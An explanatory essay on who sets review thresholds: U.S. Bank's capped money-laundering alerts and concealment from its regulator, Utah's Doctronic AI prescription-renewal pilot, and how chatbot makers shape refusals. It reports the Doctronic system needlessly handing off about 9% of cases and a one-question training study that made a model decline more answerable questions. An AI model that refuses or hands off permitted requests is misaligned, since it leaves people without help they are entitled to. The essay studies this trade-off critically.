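In December 2009 the officer in charge of the anti-money-laundering program wrote to the chief compliance officer about the workload. He expected suspicious activity reports that year to be up 47% from 2007 and law enforcement inquiries to be up 123%, while staff had grown by 15.6%. He asked for a meeting about hiring, got no answer and asked again in April 2010. Several months later the bank hired two investigators.

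That July, employees worked out how to review customers whose records the authorities had subpoenaed, which would have added about 340 alerts a month. The same officer replied that this was not practical until the bank had staff for it. The bank didn't adopt a narrower version limited to grand jury subpoenas either.

The cost rule predicts that a bank short of reviewers will hand off fewer cases, but it also requires the bank to estimate the harm from cases that nobody reviews. U.S. Bank had unusually good evidence for this estimate because it had been testing those cases.

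### Below-threshold testing

Investigators normally see only the cases that the software sends them, so they can't tell how many others it should have sent. Below-threshold testing gives them a sample of the rest. Suppose a bank's software leaves 10,000 cases unreviewed in a year. The bank picks 200 of them at random, and its investigators find that 10 needed review. That is 5% of the sample, which implies that the software missed about 500 cases. With a sample this small, the true number could plausibly be from about 270 to 900, but the bank at least knows that it is missing hundreds of cases.

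The same test works for a chatbot that hands off questions when its confidence is low. Nobody reviews the answers above the confidence threshold, so the bank would sample those.

From at least 2007, U.S. Bank sampled alerts from just below the limits on several Queries rather than at random. This is a good way to decide whether to move a threshold slightly, because those are the cases investigators would see next. But an estimate of the total number missed would be unreliable, because cases further from the limit are probably less suspicious.

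By October 2009, staff had tested 47 items, and 17 of them led to a report to FinCEN. The officer's memo gave this as 26%, but 17 out of 47 is 36%. In November 2011, the employee who ran the tests put the rate over the past year at 30% to 80% for the four Queries tested, while FinCEN gives an average of 50%. Investigators would have had to open about two cases just below U.S. Bank's limits to find one that mattered, compared with 20 in the invented example. Members of the tuning committee wanted to lower the limits, but the bank had nobody to investigate the extra alerts.

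In April 2012 the bank stopped testing. According to the minutes, the reason was that most of the suspicious customers the tests found would eventually move above the limit and get a review anyway. The employee who made this argument acknowledged that it rested on a small sample. Fewer than half of the customers in that sample had moved above the limit, and the argument did not account for how long the others might go on moving money before they did. The main reason for stopping, as U.S. Bancorp later accepted, was that the tests kept finding suspicious activity that the bank lacked the staff to deal with. The employee who wrote the minutes left this out partly because the OCC could ask to read them.

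An examiner who read those minutes would have found a decision, a date and a plausible reason. She would have had to ask for the figures behind the word "majority" to discover that the reason was false.

### What the bank told its regulator

The OCC's examiner repeatedly warned bank officials against basing the level of monitoring on the size of the staff. FinCEN had also told the industry that it considered it reckless to cap alerts based on staffing.

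In 2008 and 2010 the bank gave the OCC documents with monthly targets for Security Blanket alerts, the number of Query alerts that staff were working on, and results from the below-threshold tests. But bank officials did not disclose that resources determined the caps, even when the OCC asked how they managed alerts. The OCC might have worked this out from the numbers, but a falling quota could also have meant that the bank was concentrating on better Queries, which was the explanation given in the memoranda.

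The bank hired a new anti-money-laundering officer in July 2012, and he soon ordered an end to the Security Blanket quota. In February 2013 the bank replaced it with fixed score thresholds, chosen to produce about 500 alerts a month. The monthly total varied between 380 and 610. The thresholds were still the old quota in another form, although a score would look like a judgment about risk to anyone who checked the settings. The caps on Queries stayed until 2014.

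The chief compliance officer who had received the 2009 memo kept control of the program after he was promoted. He discouraged his successor and the new anti-money-laundering officer from removing or disclosing the caps, telling them that the OCC knew about the bank's practices and had at least tacitly approved. In 2013 they prepared slides for the chief executive that described the caps as manipulation of the system's output, but the former chief compliance officer deleted the references. The same year, the previous anti-money-laundering officer told another manager that the program was an effort to use "smoke and mirrors" on the OCC.

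The OCC had recommended an independent test, which might have exposed the limits earlier. Instead, the employee who managed SearchSpace wrote the validation himself and asked a colleague to sign that he had read it. He told the colleague that outside auditors would cost tens of thousands of dollars and that the colleague's signature would be enough "until we are forced to go there".

The concealment began to fail in February 2014, when a new OCC examiner who had worked at the bank found evidence that it was restricting alerts. After months of incomplete answers, the bank's new chief risk officer had it hire outside lawyers to investigate.

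### What the caps missed

The OCC ordered changes in the OCC's *Consent Order* (2015), whose findings the bank neither admitted nor denied. It required "statistically valid processes" to validate thresholds, enough staff to clear alerts, and a review of past transactions. That review produced 24,179 further alerts and 2,121 late reports on transactions worth $719,465,772. FinCEN breaks the late reports down by cause:

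| Area reviewed | Late reports | Value of transactions |
|---|---|---|
| Alert caps | 987 | Over $220 million |
| Queries, in a separate review | 541 | Over $90 million |
| Transfers through Western Union at the bank's branches | 431 | Over $12 million |
| High-risk customers and cash vault services | 162 | Over $380 million |

FinCEN attributes the first 1,528 of these late reports to alert suppression. They make up nearly three-quarters of the late reports but less than half of the money. The Western Union transfers were a separate failure, because the software did not monitor transfers by people without an account.

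The review produced about one late report for every eleven new alerts, a far lower rate than in the bank's own tests. It probably included transactions well below the old limits, where suspicious cases are rarer, and it covered other failures too. It looked only at periods of about six months, so the number of reports missed over the whole period is unknown.

A much smaller check would have revealed the problem. In 2014 a consultant sampled 68 accounts that Queries had flagged the year before but that fell below the alert limits. The consultant could find no reasonable explanation for the unusual activity in 26 of them, or 38%.

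On 15 February 2018 federal prosecutors charged U.S. Bancorp with two felonies and agreed to defer prosecution for two years. The $528 million penalty included the OCC's $75 million, according to *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York). The penalties the agencies announced add up to $803 million, but they overlap, and the company paid $613 million, according to U.S. Bancorp (2018).

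| Agency | Announced penalty | Share of the $613 million |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | $528 million | $453 million |
| OCC | $75 million | $75 million |
| FinCEN | $185 million | $70 million |
| Federal Reserve | $15 million | $15 million |

The total covers more than the alert caps. The criminal case also covered the bank's failure to report Scott Tucker, a large customer who ran an illegal payday lending business, and FinCEN's penalty covered about 5,000 inaccurate reports of cash transactions. The Federal Reserve (2018) also required procedures to ensure that examiners got complete answers to their questions.

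By the time of the settlement, the bank had spent more than $200 million on improvements and employed 228 people whose duties included investigating alerts. That is about seven times the number of investigators it had in 2012, though the two counts may not cover exactly the same jobs.

### The penalty against a risk officer

In March 2020 FinCEN imposed a $450,000 penalty on Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, for failing to prevent violations during his tenure. A law firm's memo on the case is titled *FinCEN Imposes Its First Penalty on a Bank Compliance Officer* (2020).

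The case against LaFontaine rested on his failure to act on what he knew. According to Banking Dive, FinCEN's director said that subordinates and regulators had warned him that capping alerts was "dangerous and ill-advised". The OCC, which ordered him to pay a separate $50,000, found that he had known about critical staff shortages as early as 2009. The shortages then lasted at least five years. According to BankersOnline's *OCC penalizes former U.S. Bank officer*, the OCC faulted him for failing to correct the shortages and the suppression of alerts or to report them to his superiors. By this reasoning, an officer who can't hire staff must still report a shortage to those who can.

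LaFontaine neither admitted nor denied the OCC's findings. His spokesman said that he had overseen the program for only part of his tenure and had worked hard to comply with the law, according to Fox Business' *Feds hit ex-U.S. Bancorp exec with $450,000 money-laundering fine*.

ACFCS, an association for financial crime specialists, reported that some people thought such a penalty might be unlawful because only anti-money-laundering officers and the board are accountable for gaps in a program. At U.S. Bank, the anti-money-laundering officer had asked for more staff in writing and depended on others to approve them. If he were the only person below the board accountable for the alert limits, executives could refuse him the staff and leave him responsible for the result.

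### New York's rule on thresholds

New York's rule 3 NYCRR Part 504, in force since January 2017, requires firms to document how they choose which transactions to investigate. It applies to banks that New York charters or licenses, and to state-licensed check cashers and money transmitters. U.S. Bank has a national charter, so the rule would not have applied to it, but many of the bank's failures were in areas the rule covers.

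The rule, as published by Justia, requires a firm to document its detection scenarios and "the underlying assumptions, parameters, and thresholds". The firm must keep checking that these are still relevant, and have policies ensuring that changes are "defined, managed, controlled, reported, and audited". The rule also calls for funding, qualified staff, and a written process for deciding which alerts lead to a report and who makes that decision.

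U.S. Bank's capped Queries would probably have failed the documentation requirement, since the minutes gave no reason for the caps. For the 2013 score thresholds, the bank would have had to document its real assumption, such as "our investigators can handle 500 of these a month". Part 504 doesn't mention below-threshold testing by name, but a firm would struggle to show that a threshold was still appropriate without looking at cases below it.

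Each year by 15 April, the board or a senior officer must certify that the program complies and that they have reviewed the necessary documents and taken "all steps necessary" to confirm this, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NYDFS Issues Regulation Addressing Anti-Money Laundering Transaction Monitoring and Filtering Requirements* (2016). Federal rules required a board-approved program and a designated officer but no such annual certification, according to Mondaq's *NYS Department of Financial Services Outlines Requirements for Transaction Monitoring*.

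The draft of the New York Department of Financial Services' *Banking Division Transaction Monitoring and Filtering Program Requirements and Certifications* was stricter than the final rule. It would have forbidden a firm to change its program on the grounds that it lacked the resources to review the alerts, which is almost exactly what U.S. Bank did. The final rule dropped the ban and instead requires firms to document any area that needs material improvement and their plans to fix it. WilmerHale's *NYDFS Issues Final Rule Requiring Certification of Compliance* (2016) adds that the listed features of a monitoring program became mandatory only "to the extent they are applicable".

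The draft also threatened compliance officers with criminal penalties for an incorrect certification. The American Bankers Association objected that this would make officers liable for actions outside their control and deter good candidates, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2016). The final version removed that threat, and signatories now certify to the best of their knowledge. The objection about control was reasonable, because a compliance officer may not set the budget. The board, which can sign instead, can approve more staff but may know much less about the thresholds.

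### The limits of any staff

Banks can fairly object that some limit is unavoidable because staff are always finite. If U.S. Bank's 30 or so investigators had tried to review every customer flagged for wire activity in June 2013, each would have had about 1,900 to review from that month alone. Even the 228 people it employed later would have had 250 each. New York's abandoned ban would have been hard to apply because the number of available reviewers affects almost any workable threshold. Banks could also have evaded it easily by giving a different reason in the minutes.

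Federal regulators have moved towards the banks' position. A rule that FinCEN proposed in April 2026 would let banks shift resources away from lower-risk customers and activities without fear of criticism for the shift alone, as long as reasonably designed risk assessments and controls supported it (DLA Piper, 2026). Once a bank had properly established its program, regulators could take certain actions only over the most serious deficiencies in how the bank carried it out (FinCEN, 2026). The Federal Reserve made a similar proposal in July. These program rules were still proposals in late October, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026).

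U.S. Bank would have had trouble defending its caps even under the proposed rule. It could have justified moving investigators from the Security Blanket to more productive Queries. But its own tests showed that the capped Queries were missing reportable activity at a very high rate, and the bank responded by ending the tests.

A bank with too few reviewers can put the trade-off in writing. Suppose each review in the invented example takes half an hour. Reviewing all 10,000 cases would take 5,000 hours, nearly a year's work for three investigators, and would find about 500 cases that matter. The bank might hire the three investigators or decide that they would be more useful elsewhere. If it keeps the alert limit, someone with power over the budget should approve it in a document that includes the estimate of 500 missed cases, and the bank should draw a new sample the next year. If 40 of the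 200 cases in that sample need review, the estimate rises to 2,000 and the bank has to decide again.

The person who approves the limit may still accept too many missed cases, especially since most of the harm from laundered money falls on people outside the bank. But a regulator who can read the estimate can object to it within a year. In 2014, five years after the memo that reported 17 missed cases out of 47, the OCC was still asking U.S. Bank how it managed its alerts.

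## Utah's AI prescription renewals: a public agreement with unpublished triggers

A Utah state office negotiated and published the rules for an AI system that renews prescriptions. The system belongs to Doctronic, a company that runs a health chatbot and offers video appointments with physicians. For medicines a patient already takes, the system either renews the prescription or hands the case to a physician. The published rules name every drug the system may renew, but they don't give the values at which it hands off a case.

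The rules for the renewals are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*. It is still titled a draft, but the office, the company and the state's Division of Professional Licensing signed it on 23 and 24 October 2025. Utah law allows the office to suspend certain rules for a company that wants to test an AI product. For Doctronic, the state agreed not to enforce rules that reserve prescribing for licensed professionals. Doctronic wrote the safety protocol, which the agreement makes binding. The company started renewing prescriptions in December, according to The Salt Lake Tribune (2026).

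### From request to renewal

Suppose Ray, a patient in rural Utah, takes the blood thinner apixaban because an irregular heartbeat puts him at risk of a stroke. His prescription has run out, and the nearest clinic has no appointments for a month. He creates an account with Doctronic, proves his identity and photographs his pill bottle. If the software can't read the label or match the name on it to his, it declines his request and gives him an email address for technical support.

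If the photograph is clear, the system looks Ray up in Surescripts, a national prescription network. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it sends the case to a physician. Otherwise, the chatbot asks him about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and tests. The system then either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or hands him off. According to Medical Economics (2026), a renewal costs $4, and patients the system doesn't clear can have a free video visit.

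Ray can also ask for a physician at any point, and Doctronic has to show him this option throughout. The pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to a Doctronic physician. This safeguard is useful because it doesn't depend on the system's judgment. A pharmacist who has just sold Ray ibuprofen, which raises the risk of bleeding with apixaban, could question a renewal the chatbot had approved.

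### What the agreement fixes and leaves open

| Subject | What the agreement fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | A list of 192, with no controlled substances | How many times a patient may renew each drug before seeing a clinician |
| Type of request | Renewals only, with no new prescriptions or changes of treatment | |
| Conflicting information | Hand-off if Surescripts shows a newer prescription | Which other conflicts lead to a hand-off |
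| Difficult cases | Hand-off if clinical complexity exceeds "predetermined safety thresholds" | The thresholds, and how the system measures complexity |
| Physicians' review | Before issue for the first 250 patients, afterwards for the next 1,000, then 5–10% of renewals each month | How soon after issue the later reviews must take place |
| Performance | Measures such as how often physicians agree with the AI | What result is good enough |

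An outsider can check most of the fixed rules. For example, the system may renew apixaban, which is on the list, but not oxycodone, which isn't. An outsider can't check "complexity" in the same way, because it could be a score from a model, a count of the patient's illnesses or an instruction in a prompt. If Ray takes six other medicines and has mild kidney disease, nobody can tell from the agreement whether the system would refer him to a physician.

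Keeping the trigger values secret may discourage people from adjusting their answers, as with robo-advisers, but Doctronic could still give the values to the state. The office treats the company's application as a protected record, so it may have more information than it has published.

### Whether later documents give the values

The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), a letter to the state's medical board, describes the hand-off rules in similar words and gives no values. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) is much more specific about a few drugs.

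For apixaban and two other drugs that prevent clots, the office proposed a fixed set of questions before each renewal. The questions cover signs of bleeding, recent use of aspirin or similar painkillers, and recent or planned medical procedures. A "yes" to any of them would send the patient to a physician. If Ray reported unusual bruises, he would be handed off regardless of his other answers. He would also need current laboratory results on file, a physician visit at about day 90 and another review every six months.

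Patients on long-term prednisone, a steroid, would need a visit at day 60 and then every quarter. The office also wanted to remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats. In July, Perrone (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that several drugs had come off the list, including one for irregular heartbeats. That confirms one of the proposals, but not the new questions or visits.

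The original list also includes ticagrelor, which prevents clots in much the same way as clopidogrel, one of the three drugs with the new questions. The memo doesn't name ticagrelor. Unless it has since been removed from the list, patients who take it have to rely on the unpublished complexity thresholds, like patients on most of the other drugs.

The memo is also inconsistent about blood tests. One of its arguments for the pilot is that the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. A few pages later, it calls for laboratory results before the system renews apixaban and a blood test within 30 days of the first refill of chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug.

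### What the system can't see

If Ray's kidneys have weakened since last year, apixaban may build up in his blood. A test in his doctor's files might show the change, but Ray may not know about it, and Surescripts holds his prescription history, not his test results. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," according to a *JAMA Internal Medicine* article on the pilot, quoted in Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026).

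The office considered requiring either access to the patient's medical record or a free video visit. It decided that Doctronic should recommend these but let patients refuse both and give a reason. It argued that pharmacists, telehealth companies and busy clinics already renew prescriptions without a full record. A strict requirement would also exclude many people without a regular doctor, who make up about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate. The resulting delays could also harm patients. For example, missing doses of apixaban would raise Ray's risk of a stroke.

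This is a fair argument for keeping the service open to people without records. But by the memo's own account, past test results matter most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot treats. The pilot could have let patients refuse and still handed off those on the riskiest drugs.

### How the review loosens

The agreement sets the number at 250 patients in total, but later accounts apply it to each drug class. Medical Economics reported in January that physicians would review the first 250 decisions in each class, and Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's note, gives the same rule. Nonalgorithmic still described it that way in November. The state's April letter and May memo give no number. The pilot probably now uses the per-class rule, but that rule isn't in the signed agreement.

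The agreement lists nine drug classes, so 250 reviews in each would mean 2,250 before issue, compared with 250 under a single count. Counting by class is also safer. Under a single count, 250 patients on blood pressure pills could end the advance review of blood thinners, even if hardly anyone had yet asked for one.

Accounts of the next stage also differ. Under the agreement, physicians check every decision for the next 1,000 patients after the prescription is issued. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check a 10% sample at this stage. If each patient had one renewal, that would mean 100 reviews instead of 1,000.

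Staged review is better at finding common errors than rare ones. Suppose the system makes a dangerous renewal once in 1,000 cases. There is a 78% chance that the first 250 cases include none, and a 29% chance that the first 1,250 do. If the system then handles 1,000 renewals a month and physicians check 5–10% of them at random, they will come across a dangerous one every 10 to 20 months on average.

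Utah uses a similar scheme for a pilot with Nolla Health that lets an AI system issue new prescriptions for acne. The pilot began on 5 October 2026. The Becker's Hospital Review article *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026) gives the details of Nolla's review.

| | Doctronic, under the signed agreement | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Renewing prescriptions for 192 drugs | Starting treatment from a short list of acne drugs applied to the skin |
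| Physician approves before issue | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Physician reviews afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th patient |
| Later checks | 5–10% of renewals each month | A weekly sample |
| Chance that a 1-in-100 error appears before advance approval ends | 92% | 63% |

The shorter review at Nolla may be reasonable, because a wrong acne cream is less likely to cause serious harm than a wrong blood thinner. But a clinician has already prescribed the drug to a Doctronic patient, while a Nolla patient may have a different skin condition that nobody has diagnosed. Stevens (2026) reported in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that the state announced outside evaluators along with its new pilots.

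A count of patients also doesn't measure safety. The Utah Department of Commerce wrote to the medical board that Doctronic would have to demonstrate "consistent safety" before moving to the next phase, but the letter didn't include a qualifying rate of agreement or error. The threshold for loosening the review is therefore as vague as the one for handing off a patient.

### The first five months

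In May the state published results from the first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* and Fierce Healthcare give the same percentages from the state's data sheet. The table converts them to cases per 1,000.

| Outcome | Share | Cases per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 72% of all cases | 720 |
| – Physician agreed | 91% of these | 655 |
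| – Physician wanted more information | 9% of these | 65 |
| AI handed off the case | 28% of all cases | 280 |
| – Physician judged the hand-off appropriate | 69% of these | 193 |
| – Physician judged it overly cautious | 31% of these | 87 |

About 9% of all cases were therefore needless hand-offs. The cost of these visits isn't high. At $39 each, the price of Doctronic's ordinary video visits, 280 hand-offs would cost $10,920, or about $57 for each one that was needed. The state's AI office called the caution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. It wanted fewer needless hand-offs in the long term but added that "we aren't rushing to see that happen".

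The more worrying cases are the 65 in which the AI would have renewed the prescription but the physician wanted more information. In the pilot's first phase, a physician catches these before the patient gets the drug. Once physicians check only 5–10% of renewals, most such cases would go through.

Doctronic sent the disputed renewals to a second physician and reported that at least one of the two approved in 97% of cases, leaving about 22 renewals per 1,000 cases that neither supported. Because the second physician saw only the cases in which the first had disagreed with the AI, this step could only raise the agreement rate. A second physician would probably also have objected to some of the other 655 renewals. The 91% agreement rate is a better guide to how often a single physician agrees with the AI.

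Doctronic's own physicians reviewed each renewal based on the information the AI had gathered. They could notice a missing blood test but could not know that its result would have been bad. Still, because they reviewed every case, they tested both sides of the threshold, a practice U.S. Bank stopped when the results became inconvenient.

### Who can change the thresholds

Adam Oskowitz, a physician who co-founded Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals and reduce overly cautious hand-offs. Suppose raising the complexity threshold removed 60 of the 87 needless hand-offs per 1,000 cases, but also 10 of the 193 needed ones. Patients would wait less and Doctronic would save physicians' time, but ten people who needed a physician would have their prescriptions renewed without seeing one.

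The agreement doesn't clearly require anyone outside Doctronic to approve changes to the complexity thresholds. The AI office's director can amend the safety protocol in writing, in consultation with the licensing division. Cutting the first 250 reviews to 100 would need such an amendment because the protocol specifies the number. The protocol doesn't specify the complexity thresholds, and it already provides for regular updates to "safety parameters", so Doctronic could probably change the thresholds on its own. The office could use its power to impose extra safeguards to require notice of every change.

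Doctronic also promises to record every decision point and make the record available for review, but the agreement doesn't specify who may review it or how long the company must keep it. It also doesn't require log entries to include the threshold in force at the time, which a complete record would need. Ray has no clear right to see his own entries, because the agreement exempts the AI system from the usual telehealth duty to keep medical records and make them available to patients.

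The state receives monthly reports with the number of renewals the AI accepted and denied, how often physicians agreed with it, and excerpts from a random sample of cases. Doctronic also has to report complaints and any harm it learns about, but it doesn't have to report threshold values or changes to them. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's web page on the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the office had received two monthly reports after about three months. It had also agreed with the company to concentrate on safety data before measuring wider benefits.

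### The October figures

On 22 October, the public radio station KUER and the Utah Investigative Journalism Project published data that Doctronic had reported to the state. According to Nonalgorithmic, patients made 2,317 refill requests from January through September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. That is at most 26%, compared with 72% in the May figures.

The two sets of figures probably have different denominators. The May figures divide cases into renewals and hand-offs, so they seem to cover only requests that reached a decision. The October total may also include people who failed the identity check, asked for a drug that wasn't on the list, or gave up. If 600 renewals were 72% of the decisions, the AI decided about 830 cases, and nearly 1,500 requests ended before a decision.

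Alternatively, most of the 2,317 requests may have reached a decision. In that case the AI failed to complete about three-quarters of them, perhaps because the state's new rules for riskier drugs led to many more hand-offs after May. I think early exits are more likely, since a patient has to get through several checks before the medical questions begin. The published totals don't show which explanation is right, and the agreement doesn't explicitly require the company to count requests that end before a decision.

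A patient who can't get past the photograph of the pill bottle may go without medicine, and physicians' agreement with the AI's decisions doesn't measure this problem. The October data also weaken the case for loosening the review soon. If only completed renewals count towards the 250 in each class, at most two of the nine classes could have reached that number by the end of September.

Physicians flagged 13 of the reviewed renewals for safety concerns after two physicians had disagreed with the AI. If they reviewed about 600 renewals, that is roughly 2%, close to the 3% that neither physician supported in the May figures. Doctronic has publicly claimed 97% agreement and no adverse events. In the fall, the state was still checking the company's results with ten volunteer clinicians.

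### Who answers for a bad renewal

The agreement makes Doctronic "fully responsible" for monitoring and running the system, preserves patients' legal remedies, and requires the company to cover claims against the state that arise from the pilot. But it doesn't require the company to appoint a threshold owner, so no particular person has to answer for the level at which the system would have handed off Ray.

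The clinician named on Ray's prescription has unusual protection. The licensing division agreed not to enforce certain rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against a clinician just for being the named prescriber of an AI renewal, as long as that clinician doesn't deal directly with the patient or another provider. A clinician could therefore be named on thousands of renewals without reading them and face no discipline from the division for that alone. This protection doesn't cover lawsuits by patients.

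Doctronic's terms of service could make such a lawsuit difficult. In May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy found that the terms denied malpractice liability and any doctor–patient relationship. The terms also capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 a renewal, Ray's cap would almost certainly be $200, which would cover little of a hospital stay for a bleed. The office proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot. The *JAMA Internal Medicine* article, published at the end of August, still described terms that capped damages and required individual arbitration.

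The company says it has a malpractice policy for its AI, according to Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026). Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace that courts hadn't worked out whether a company in this position has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription.

### The medical board's objections

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the AI office on 20 April to recommend that the state suspend the pilot immediately. The 11 of 14 members who supported the letter complained that they had learned of the agreement only after the system was live, and argued that each refill requires a fresh clinical judgment about doses, side effects and interactions. The letter gives the agreement's date as 6 January 2026, but the parties had signed it more than ten weeks earlier. Doctronic had promised in its protocol to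 share performance results with the board.

The state refused the next day. In its letter, it pointed out that a physician was reviewing every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, that medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch, and that the AI office could change or cancel the pilot. It also noted that the board's role was advisory and suggested that the members had bypassed the open meetings law by writing outside a public meeting. Alan Smith, the board's chair, speaking for himself, told Perrone that the state's attitude was: "Yes this is going on. And no, you don’t have a say in it."

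The state addressed the immediate danger well, because if a physician reads every case before a renewal is issued, a bad threshold mostly wastes physicians' time. But this advance review is temporary, and the later phases would allow renewals without clinical judgment, which the board objected to. To answer that objection, the state would need to say how safe the system must prove to be before the review is relaxed, and which patients would still reach a physician afterwards.

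Relations seem to have improved since. The state had invited the board to review the pilot's data, and by August the AI office and the board had set up a joint working group, according to Fierce Healthcare. Outside pressure continued, and in June the American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the board urging strong safeguards and physician oversight. The state also reported that an outside security test had found potential weaknesses under deliberate misuse, but judged that the pilot's safeguards substantially limited the risk to typical users.

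The agreement's first 12 months ended in October 2026. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) listed Doctronic among the state's pilots that month, and Nonalgorithmic described the service as open in November, which suggests that the state extended the agreement. The agreement allows only one extension, of up to 12 months, so the pilot would need a new legal basis to continue beyond October 2027.

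## General-purpose chatbots: limits set by the model's maker

Ray could also open ChatGPT and ask whether he can take ibuprofen for a sore knee while he is on apixaban. The company that built the model decides whether he gets a plain answer, a warning or a refusal, and no state office negotiated the rules. The company does the same for everyone else who asks about money, law or health. A general-purpose chatbot usually has no pharmacist or adviser who can take over the question, so when it tells Ray to ask his doctor, it is hedging or declining rather than handing him off.

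### How a maker shapes the answer

Makers publish two kinds of rules. A usage policy binds the people and companies that use the model. A behaviour document, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for Claude, describes how the maker wants the model to act. Neither affects the model's answers until the maker builds it into the system.

A model's maker can set these limits through training. The maker shows the model examples of good answers, then rewards the kinds of answers that human raters prefer or automatic checks score highly. If raters prefer a short reply about ibuprofen to one with three warnings, the model learns to warn less often, although nobody has set a numerical threshold.

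The maker can also write a system prompt, text that the model receives before the user's first message and the user normally doesn't see. Adding "recommend a professional for medical questions" to it could produce more hedges the same day, without retraining.

Finally, the maker can run a classifier alongside the model. This is a separate program that scores Ray's message, for instance on how likely it is to describe an emergency. If the score is above a threshold, the program sends the conversation to a different model or shows a fixed reply. The threshold is a number, like the 0.4 in Amazon Lex, but it is stored on the maker's servers and customers can't look it up.

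Ray can't tell which of these produced the warning he reads. A bank that rents the model adds its own prompt and code, so its pension chatbot might hand off every question below 94% confidence, while the maker's training still affects how the model words its other answers.

### What OpenAI requires of its customers

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit customers from building or offering tools that give others "tailored advice that requires a license" without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. Customers also may not imply that the AI holds professional credentials. A separate rule requires human review before anyone uses the models to automate high-stakes actions in areas such as credit, insurance, law and medicine.

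These rules apply to the bank, not to the model. If the bank used OpenAI's model to recommend pension transfers, it would probably have to involve an adviser. But the policy doesn't specify whether the adviser must read every answer, check a sample or only approve the design. It contains no confidence level, sum of money or list of drugs like the one in Utah's agreement with Doctronic, so an examiner couldn't use it to decide whether handing off below 94% was enough.

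OpenAI's rule on advice used to be broader. An October 2025 copy of its *Usage policies* prohibited any "provision of tailored advice" that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. Read literally, that could cover Ray's question about his own tablets. ChatGPT did not stop giving legal or medical advice, though many users thought it would, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT will still offer medical and legal advice*. The law firm Baker Donelson told clients in *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* that people could still ask for legal, medical and financial advice, and that the revisions were essentially meant to limit liability. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes Google and Anthropic as protecting themselves in a similar way.

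The current wording is closer to how people use ChatGPT, because it restricts tools that advise other people and leaves Ray free to ask for himself. The change is hard to date from OpenAI's changelog, which has 14 dated entries going back to February 2021. The latest, from 21 October 2026, lists new wording on training other models, children, high-stakes uses and national security. It doesn't mention the rule on licensed advice, although "high-stakes uses" may be meant to include it, so readers have to compare old copies of the policy to see what changed.

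The changelog also covers only the rules for customers. ChatGPT could warn half as many people about drug interactions this month as last month without a change to the policy or a new changelog entry. In October 2025 users saw a rule and wrongly inferred that the model had changed. The opposite mistake, assuming the model behaves as before because the rule hasn't changed, is harder to notice.

### Changing a model with one question

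Very little training can change when a model withholds an answer. Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, did this by training on a single arithmetic question about a 36-minute payphone call. The price falls to 20 cents a minute after the sixteenth minute, but the question leaves out the price before that, so it can't be answered. Models' written reasoning often mentions the missing price, but they make one up and give an exact total anyway. Even when Qwen3-4B, a small open model, explicitly noted such a gap, it made up an answer more than 40% of the time.

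The method uses two copies of the same model. One copy receives an instruction to answer if the question contains enough information and to abstain if it doesn't. The other copy receives only the question and writes an attempt. At each token, the researchers compare the probabilities that the two copies give to every possible next token:

loss = average over *t* of *D*( *P*(next token | question, text so far) ‖ *P*₀(next token | instruction, question, text so far) )

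*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. Lowering the loss trains the second copy to behave as if it had received the instruction. Nobody has to supply a correct answer or label the question as unanswerable. Li and Gu made ten updates, each based on 32 attempts at the payphone question, and then tested the model on 744 other questions in mathematics, history and science.

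| Version of Qwen3-4B | Unanswerable questions it correctly declined | Answerable questions it got right | Answerable questions it declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.0% | 90.6% | 0.0% |
| Instruction added to the prompt | 74.8% | 90.3% | 0.6% |
| Trained on 1,120 questions | 76.7% | 90.0% | 0.9% |
| Trained on the payphone question | 86.1% | 87.1% | 3.2% |

Based on the percentages, about 404 of the test questions were unanswerable and 340 were answerable. The model trained on one question correctly declined 158 more questions than the original and got 12 fewer right. The gain is much larger than the loss partly because more than half of the test questions were unanswerable. If only 20 of every 1,000 questions that people really ask were unanswerable, the same rates would produce about 8 more correct refusals and about 34 fewer right answers. The training would then be worthwhile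 only if a made-up answer were more than four times as bad as a missing right one, which may well be true for questions about blood thinners but probably isn't for questions about payphones.

The choice of training question matters too. When the researchers restored the missing price and trained on that version, the model declined no more unanswerable questions than before. Two other unanswerable questions, from the middle of the researchers' ranking, raised correct refusals to about 82% but made the model decline 6.5% to 6.8% of answerable ones, twice as many as the payphone question did. Two from the bottom of the ranking changed almost nothing. The people who chose the training data in effect set a threshold without specifying one.

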